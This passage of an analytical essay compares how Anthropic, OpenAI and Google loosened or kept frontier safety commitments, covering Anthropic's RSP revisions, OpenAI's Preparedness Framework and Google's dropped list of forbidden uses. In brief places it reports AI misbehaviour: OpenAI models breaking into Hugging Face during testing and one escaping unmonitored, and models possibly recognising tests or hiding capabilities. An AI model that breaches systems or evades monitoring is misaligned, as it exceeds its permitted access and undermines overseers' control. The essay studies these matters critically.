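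| Speed up AI research dramatically | Carry out security, monitoring and testing projects, and report on them with external review | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by top-tier states, malicious staff up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

The last two columns differ more as the capabilities become more dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the first capability. For the last one, it says that it expects to lead the industry but can't guarantee how safe its models will be.

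Williams and Freund say the main loss is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. They also note that Anthropic no longer has to produce a full safety argument at the AI R&D-4 level, and that it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

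One argument for the changes is that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Some of its promises are now unconditional, whereas the exit clause had in principle made all of them conditional. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic also covers models it uses only internally and explains why it decided to go ahead. No other frontier company did this in a structured way.

They defend the change overall by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would mean falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exit clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option, and had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they think Anthropic could have promised more than it did, such as a minimum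 number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither would have required it to leave the frontier. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

### What replaced the promise to pause

The closest replacement is three commitments in Appendix A that depend on competitors' progress and safeguards. The first is the promise to delay a highly capable model while Anthropic has a clear lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safety, and delay its own work until it does. The third applies when one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic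 could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the omission is deliberate. The standard of proof also favours going ahead, since Anthropic has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals' models or safeguards, which it will often lack. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

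Risk Reports may be the more important replacement. In each one, Anthropic must estimate the danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must do more if it concludes that the industry's systems pose a high risk and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. In that case, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of staying at the frontier, including for safety research and policy, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

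In effect, Anthropic has promised to write down its frontier argument whenever it relies on that argument in this way, so outsiders could compare the influence it expected with what it later achieved. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the risk is high enough to trigger these duties, and nothing in the report can stop a release.

Outside experts will review some of the reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and can publish criticism of both the reasoning and the redactions. Version 3.0 requires a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. No model met that standard in February, though Anthropic had already begun trial reviews.

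Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company now argues its case. It breaks the danger from misaligned models into a series of claims, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists ways it could be wrong. One is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. These details give critics much more to examine than a bare assurance would, but an admission that the tests may be misleading might once have led to a pause.

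The Frontier Safety Roadmap is now meant to push the company to act, as the old policy did. Karnofsky thinks the RSP worked best when its targets were demanding but achievable. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about biological weapons without the ASL-3 requirement, which made many teams cooperate. So Anthropic now chooses goals it considers both useful and possible. These include unconventional security research and central records of all its important development work, which AI can search for signs of trouble. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it.

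Anthropic reported that by April 2026 it had completed two goals. It had written an internal report on how changing its data retention rules could improve its safeguards, and it had launched the security research projects, which is much easier than making them succeed. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. In October it completed the more difficult goal of beating its outside testers at finding jailbreaks, about which it had expressed only "moderate confidence". That month it also added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

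The Roadmap's goals involve real work, but they are based on how much protection Anthropic can provide, whereas the old requirements were based on how much a dangerous model would need. If Anthropic can provide less protection than a model needs, it can reach every goal and still have models that it can't make safe.

### Four amendments in four months

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. It did not give competition as a reason for any of these changes.

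| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and says that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request external reviews and approve reviewers, and requires Anthropic to brief it regularly |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
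| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again, limits access to unredacted reports, and requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction |

Version 3.2 strengthened the policy. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about reviewers, and the Trust could not request a review itself.

Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no rule requires it. This addition is harder to value, because Anthropic was always free to do so and outsiders couldn't tell if it broke a promise to consider pausing.

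Version 3.3 changed the weapons threshold in two ways. Before, a model crossed it by giving significant help to an expert team. Now the model has to take the place of one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which is probably a higher bar. But the weapon now only has to be capable of as much damage as COVID-19, far less than the old text required.

The AI research threshold matters most because Appendix A and compulsory external review both depend on it. By version 3.4, a model could cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year of doubled progress is equivalent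 to an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic also settled a difficult case in version 3.4. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its normal rate, but automated research keeps it at the normal rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady trend may just continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also means Anthropic could rely heavily on automated research for years without being required to delay.

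Anthropic has narrowed access to its full Risk Reports. In version 3.0, it promised to show the unredacted text to all staff with normal clearance, and noted that they could object if the public version was misleading. It now has to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, while the others see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. These are ordinary reasons, but the change relaxes one of the few checks that did not depend on senior management.

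None of these changes directly affects Anthropic's legal duties, which it meets through separate documents, mainly its Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control, so some risks missing from the RSP still appear in a document with legal force. California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with it. Because the RSP is separate, Anthropic can promise more in it than the law demands and can withdraw those promises without breaking the law.

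In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article written by AI, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. If that part is the AI research threshold, Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on whether it has a clear lead.

At the end of that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It did not amend the RSP to require the pause, and version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

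### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critic who had asked employees about Claude 3 says that they described the RSP as a binding commitment more than a dozen times, and that none of them said it applied only if other companies adopted something similar. Another critic argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the if-then structure, and that some had chosen careers relying on that structure.

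Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change radically, and would never have agreed that only the details could change. He thought the claims about broken promises probably had some truth to them, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it. He also pointed to his earlier writing, which recommended exit clauses and treated regulation as the main purpose of such policies. The first critic agreed that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent, but objected to what everyone else had said.

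Anthropic did not violate the text of its policy. It had reserved the right to amend the policy, followed its procedure for doing so, and, at least by its own assessment, made the change before releasing a model that the old rules would have forbidden. But a company can follow the text of a policy and still break a promise if its staff have led people to rely on a firmer commitment. Judging by the critic's conversations and Anthropic's own phrase, "a public commitment not to train or deploy", outsiders had good reason to think that the company would stop.

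The exit clause strengthens this reading. It set out when Anthropic could lower its safeguards, so people could reasonably assume the company would otherwise keep its promise. But Anthropic dropped the promise without claiming that the clause's conditions had been met.

The argument that Anthropic could not have met some requirements alone is a good reason for changing the policy, but a poor answer to the charge of breaking a promise, because Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty in 2023. It had since learned that governments would not help as soon as it had hoped. Anthropic can fairly say that it made a promise it should not have made. Karnofsky comes close to this when he says that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea, and that he wishes the original RSP had not so strongly given the impression that it was such a commitment.

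He also denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since version 3.0 took a year of hard work. He wants future revisions to meet some resistance, but less than this one did. If that happens, Anthropic will find it easier to relax the Risk Reports and the other new commitments than it did to drop the promise they replaced.

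## Changes at OpenAI and Google

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it wrote into its policy the argument that a careful company must stay at the frontier. OpenAI and Google have loosened at least as many promises but have seldom made that argument. They have cited the price of computing power, the conduct of rivals and national security, and they have given no reason for some changes.

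### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-minded rival that was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it feared that the last stage of the race would leave no time for precautions. This was close to a promise never to use the frontier argument. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Later in the month it published the Charter, OpenAI (2018) attached it to written testimony for the US Congress and described it as the document that governs how the organisation approaches its mission.

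The weakness of the promise was that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned" and how close that rival was to succeeding. OpenAI has apparently never announced that a rival met the condition. It came closest to joining forces with one in November 2023. According to press reports, its board approached Anthropic about a merger just after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days. The directors were dealing with a crisis in their own company, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have applied the clause.

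The promise does not appear in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In the Charter, OpenAI had said what it would do and roughly when, but Altman predicts only that cooperation will be necessary, without saying what OpenAI would give up for it.

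Altman did not mention the old clause or cite competition as a reason for leaving it out. One possible reason is in his first principle, which warns against a few companies controlling superintelligence. A company worried about this might not want to commit its staff and computers to helping whoever is ahead. Altman did not make this argument, although the same document promises openness about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change.

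In November OpenAI proposed limits that would also bind its rivals. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the leading laboratories to agree on these limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability. A common rule could reduce risk far more than one company's promise to step aside. However, OpenAI could have proposed the rule while keeping the Charter's promise in case the others refuse.

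### Two restructurings to raise money

In March 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, moved most of its staff into a new company to raise money for computing power and salaries. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The non-profit would receive anything above that limit, and its board controlled the company.

That July OpenAI announced an investment by Microsoft. It wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead. Willison (2026) quotes this passage in a history of another of the partnership's promises, that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles. OpenAI had changed its focus long before then, releasing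 ChatGPT in November 2022. Its tax filings changed more slowly, and Willison found that in 2021 the non-profit still described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

OpenAI removed the cap on returns in its second restructuring. In December 2024 it said it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. It also pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars other large companies were investing in AI. In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

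These are two different arguments from competition. The first, a version of the frontier argument, is that OpenAI can't pursue its mission without money on the scale its rivals have. The second is that the cap is no longer needed, because it was meant to stop one company's investors from collecting an enormous share of the world's wealth, and having rivals makes that less likely.

Under the December 2024 plan, the non-profit would also have lost control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* objected that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that any wish to build AGI itself must come second. It quotes Brockman saying much the same, that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". If that is right, staying at the frontier is only a means, and OpenAI can't justify giving up control over its mission merely by showing that it would otherwise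 fall behind.

OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the restructuring in October. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business, and Microsoft owns 27%. The Fletcher School at Tufts University published an analysis concluding that the non-profit's board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The analysis treats ownership as control, but the Foundation still appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, directors must also put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. These terms partly replace the cap, though they don't limit how much investors can earn, only how directors may reason.

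The restructurings provide some of the best evidence for premise 1, that a company would lose its place at the frontier by keeping a commitment. Computing power is expensive, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had reserved the right to cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But they also weaken premise 5, that the company could not stay at the frontier by giving up less. OpenAI first presented ending the non-profit's control as the way to raise the money, then raised it with the non-profit still in charge. It changed course under pressure from critics and two state officials, who seem to have judged better than OpenAI how much the company had to give up.

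OpenAI also foresaw its need for capital. It wrote in its Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would always act to minimise conflicts of interest. But by its own account, it twice underestimated how much capital it would need.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

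The last words fixed the amount while the company's total computing power kept growing. If OpenAI had tripled that total every year, the promised amount would have come to less than 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two. The team doesn't seem to have received even that. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never came close to delivering the 20% and repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. One of those people said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end.

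Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with him that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The evidence comes from a departing leader and unnamed insiders, who may have had grievances, but OpenAI could have answered their claims by publishing how much computing power the team had used.

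OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the pledge, so it gave no reason and cited no competitor. The case is still relevant to the frontier argument, in which safety research is one of the benefits of having the best models and the most chips. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI had both, but its safety researchers couldn't get enough chips. Having the best models and the most chips doesn't guarantee premise 3, that the company will use its position for safety.

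### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

The first version of OpenAI's framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a record in the AGORA database of AI policies. OpenAI replaced it in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken steps to reduce the danger.

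This is a smaller concession than it sounds. Under the first version, OpenAI scored a model after adding safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could still count as medium. Under the second, it sorts models by what they can do and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on an AI safety forum, calls this the clearer approach. It says the old method proved little because a safeguard that works when a tester asks a dangerous question directly may still fail against someone determined to get round it.

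The important new provision in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI explains that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own precautions would achieve less. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm the release, acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

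OpenAI says that the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It does prevent an endless race, because if two companies have the same condition, neither can lower its safeguards below the other's. But a third company without the condition can still start a decline. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a careless developer releases a similar model with safeguards that score 30. Under the last condition alone, OpenAI could go down to 31, and so could every other company with the same condition.

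The rule against increasing the overall risk therefore has to be the main constraint. It permits little when each model could cause a disaster by itself. If a rival's model has a 5% chance of escaping control and OpenAI's has an independent 4% chance, the chance that at least one escapes rises from 5% to 8.8%, an increase OpenAI could hardly call negligible. Yet the clause covers all three dangers the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

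Critics took the clause as a sign that competition governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, said that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". The forum review expresses just as much distrust of OpenAI but welcomes the clause. It argues that a company without such a provision might quietly insist that its safeguards are adequate, and that the clause makes it easier to admit when they aren't.

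That benefit depends on OpenAI using the clause when it makes allowances for rivals, but it can also make them another way. When OpenAI's internal advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, under the framework the group is to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge this publicly, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without invoking the clause.

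The review also describes a weakened promise that had nothing to do with rivals. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. The second version provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it. According to the review, OpenAI had ignored the original promise, so the new wording was "weaker but more honest". The framework became stricter in other respects. For the first time, it seriously addressed the risk that a misaligned model might cause harm while OpenAI was using it internally.

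### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

The 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet the criteria of a framework that covers only severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion by limiting political uses of its products and investigating misuse.

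Experts disagreed about the change. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought the change was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". OpenAI could have given the same explanation if it had no competitors, so on its face this was an ordinary revision. Its judgement is still open to doubt, because an influence campaign could do enormous damage without killing anyone directly.

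The category returned a year later, in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and sets graded levels of danger for the other three. For manipulation, OpenAI says that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is still much the same method it chose in 2025.

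### The framework meets a critical model

OpenAI had not finished the most demanding part of its 2025 framework, which covered models with "Critical" capability. Such models could create an entirely new route to severe harm, and the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of them until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

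On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its safety framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. OpenAI has since released Astra with added safeguards.

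Between those two announcements, OpenAI said that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two immediate reasons: the finding about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It mentions no rival. OpenAI had concentrated on the dangers of releasing a model, but the incident showed that a model could do damage during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

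The new measures were stricter than the old ones. They included stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of a model's internal activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. OpenAI also paused some training and said that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research.

OpenAI's framework gave it more freedom than it seemed to, because it required a halt until OpenAI had specified a standard for Critical models but didn't specify how demanding that standard had to be. By 18 August, some Astra training was running under newly written requirements, while much of the rest was still on hold. OpenAI was thus deciding what would be safe enough while it had a valuable model waiting. It may have decided well, but under an if-then commitment, companies are supposed to make that decision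 in advance.

OpenAI does not seem to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper called full safety cases, the rigorous arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on, an "aspirational north star", and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework by early December, so it is unclear whether it will keep the clause about rivals.

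It is also unclear who will apply the new rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The terms on which DeepMind joined Google

DeepMind's founders sought safety commitments before Google bought the company in 2014. TIME later reported that they obtained a promise that the military would never use their technology and that nobody would use it for surveillance. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that they had also signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI they built. Neither company has published the terms, so outsiders can't compare the original wording with what happened.

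The ethics board had few publicly visible results. Google did not disclose its members, and press accounts describe a single meeting, in 2015. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended those talks in 2021 and that a council consisting mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023.

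The military promise weakened as Google sold DeepMind's technology through its cloud business. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied that it followed its published AI Principles. It never publicly said it was withdrawing the 2014 terms, so it never cited competition as a reason for doing so.

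The experience of DeepMind's founders is a warning about premise 3. They gained Google's money and computers, which helped DeepMind stay at the frontier, but their safety terms depended on an owner whose interests could change. A promise that outsiders could enforce might have lasted longer. Delaware's conditions for OpenAI at least give a public official some basis for objecting.

### Google's list of forbidden uses

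The principles Google relied on in 2024 dated from June 2018, when employees were protesting against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google listed four kinds of AI it would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology mainly intended to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law or human rights. It said it would still work with governments and militaries in other areas.

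On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and says it will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The old list excluded some projects whatever their benefits, but the new principles allow Google to weigh the benefits of a weapon as it would those of any other product.

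In a post published with the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. This resembles the frontier argument, applied to countries instead of companies. By this reasoning, democracies can defend their values only if they stay ahead, so a company in a democracy should help its government.

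But the post doesn't explain why Google would have lost its place at the frontier by keeping the list. In 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a contract of that size would have added roughly 0.3% to its annual revenue. National security may be a good reason to help a democratic army, and military contracts bring in revenue and goodwill, but Google didn't need the revenue or the goodwill to keep building frontier models.

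In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In December the Pentagon made Gemini available to its staff on a new internal platform. Google might have won this work under its old principles, which allowed military uses other than weapons, so the change mainly affects what Google can agree to in the future.

### Safeguards that wait for the rest of the industry

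Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines dangerous abilities, called Critical Capability Levels, and matching safeguards. Google said that if a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add measures to keep the model from reaching that level unprotected. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features such policies share.

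The second version of Google's framework came out on 4 February 2025, the day the company removed its list of forbidden uses. A plan for responding to a dangerous model now "may" involve a halt. Google also said that some safeguards do much less good for society unless every company with such models adopts them. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

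Google's reasoning is strongest when applied to preventing model theft. If one company guards a dangerous model well and another leaves an equally dangerous one exposed, a determined thief will take the exposed one. But this is the simpler argument that acting alone achieves little. It is weaker while one company's model is clearly the most capable, because thieves then have a reason to prefer that model.

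Google's wording gives it more freedom than OpenAI's clause does. OpenAI may lower its existing safeguards if it can confirm that a rival is careless. Google may hold back a safeguard until others act, and it doesn't promise to announce this or to remain more careful than the least careful developer. If every company adopted Google's position, each could wait for the others without breaking its word. A year later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but paired them with reports on the remaining risk.

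The third version of Google's safety framework, released in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. By then, sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its 2024 Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Google published the report weeks after the release, and it said that it had kept its public commitments.

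### How much of this the frontier argument explains

Only Anthropic, in defending its February 2026 change, made the whole argument, from the danger of falling behind to the good a careful company can do at the frontier. OpenAI made part of it for its two restructurings. It said that it needed capital to pursue its mission, which its Charter had already linked to being at the cutting edge, but it never explained what influence over safety the extra money would give it.

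The clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks rest mainly on the simpler claim that one company's restraint is pointless when others show none. The exit clause that Anthropic widened in 2024 rested mainly on the same claim. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to a risk that a careless developer had already created. None of the three clauses requires the company to use the position it keeps at the frontier to do any good.

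Competition can influence a decision even when a company gives other reasons for it, so stated reasons are an imperfect guide. For example, a shortage of chips for safety research is easier to understand in a company that is hurrying to release products. But competition can't explain everything. If a company never claimed that it made a change to protect its influence over safety, nobody can later credit the change with having increased that influence.

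None of the three companies appears to have announced that it invoked its exit clause. OpenAI's clause requires it to tell the public, so the lack of an announcement suggests that OpenAI hasn't used it. Google made no such promise, so it could be holding back a safeguard without outsiders knowing. Anthropic dropped its clause without ever claiming that a rival had met the conditions.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Competition cited? | What replaced the promise | Nearest argument |
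|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: takes investors | Billions needed for computing power and staff | Not directly | Capped returns and control by the non-profit | Frontier argument, in part |
| OpenAI, 2023–24: reportedly fails to deliver 20% of computing power | None | No | Nothing specific | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival is careless | A rival's release could make its safeguards less useful | Yes | Four conditions | Restraint alone is pointless |
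| OpenAI, April 2025: stops tracking persuasion | Does not fit its definition of severe harm | No | Usage rules and investigations | Ordinary revision |
| OpenAI, October 2025: removes the cap on returns | Investors want ordinary shares | Yes | Foundation appoints the board, with safety terms agreed with Delaware | Frontier argument, in part |
| OpenAI, April 2026: omits the promise to assist a rival | None | No | An expectation of working with others | None stated |
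| OpenAI, August 2026: begins rewriting its safety rules | Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | No | Stricter monitoring and security, with a new framework still to come | Not a relaxation so far |
| Google, after 2014: lets DeepMind's terms lapse | None | No | Oversight by Google's own executives | None stated |
| Google, February 2025: drops its list of forbidden uses | Democracies should lead in AI | Yes, between countries | Human oversight and a weighing of benefits and risks | National security |
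| Google, February 2025: makes safeguards depend on others | Some safeguards do little unless all adopt them | Yes | Recommendations for the industry | Restraint alone is pointless |
| Anthropic, October 2024: widens its exit clause | Its own models would add little risk | Yes | A promise to press for regulation if it uses the clause | Restraint alone is pointless |
| Anthropic, May 2025: narrows protection against insiders | Jailbreaks matter more than theft | No | A narrower security standard | Ordinary revision |
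| Anthropic, February 2026: drops the promise to pause | The least careful developers would set the pace | Yes | Risk Reports, public goals and promises that depend on rivals | Frontier argument |

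## Cases in which a company kept a costly line

Premise 1 of the frontier argument is that a company that keeps a costly promise will lose its place at the frontier. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both lost money or time by holding a line, and so far both have stayed at the frontier. How much this counts against the premise depends on how much each company gave up and why.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

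Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that in a later dispute over terms, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic objected only to those two uses, which it said its contracts had never covered.

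On 26 February 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon had set a deadline for the next day. Its spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it made operational decisions. He threatened to end the partnership and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

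When the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon applied the label. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced at first that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and it might well have kept the company from staying at the frontier. Under the much narrower restrictions now in force, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

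Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations in separate courts because they relied on different laws. In August a California judge found one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

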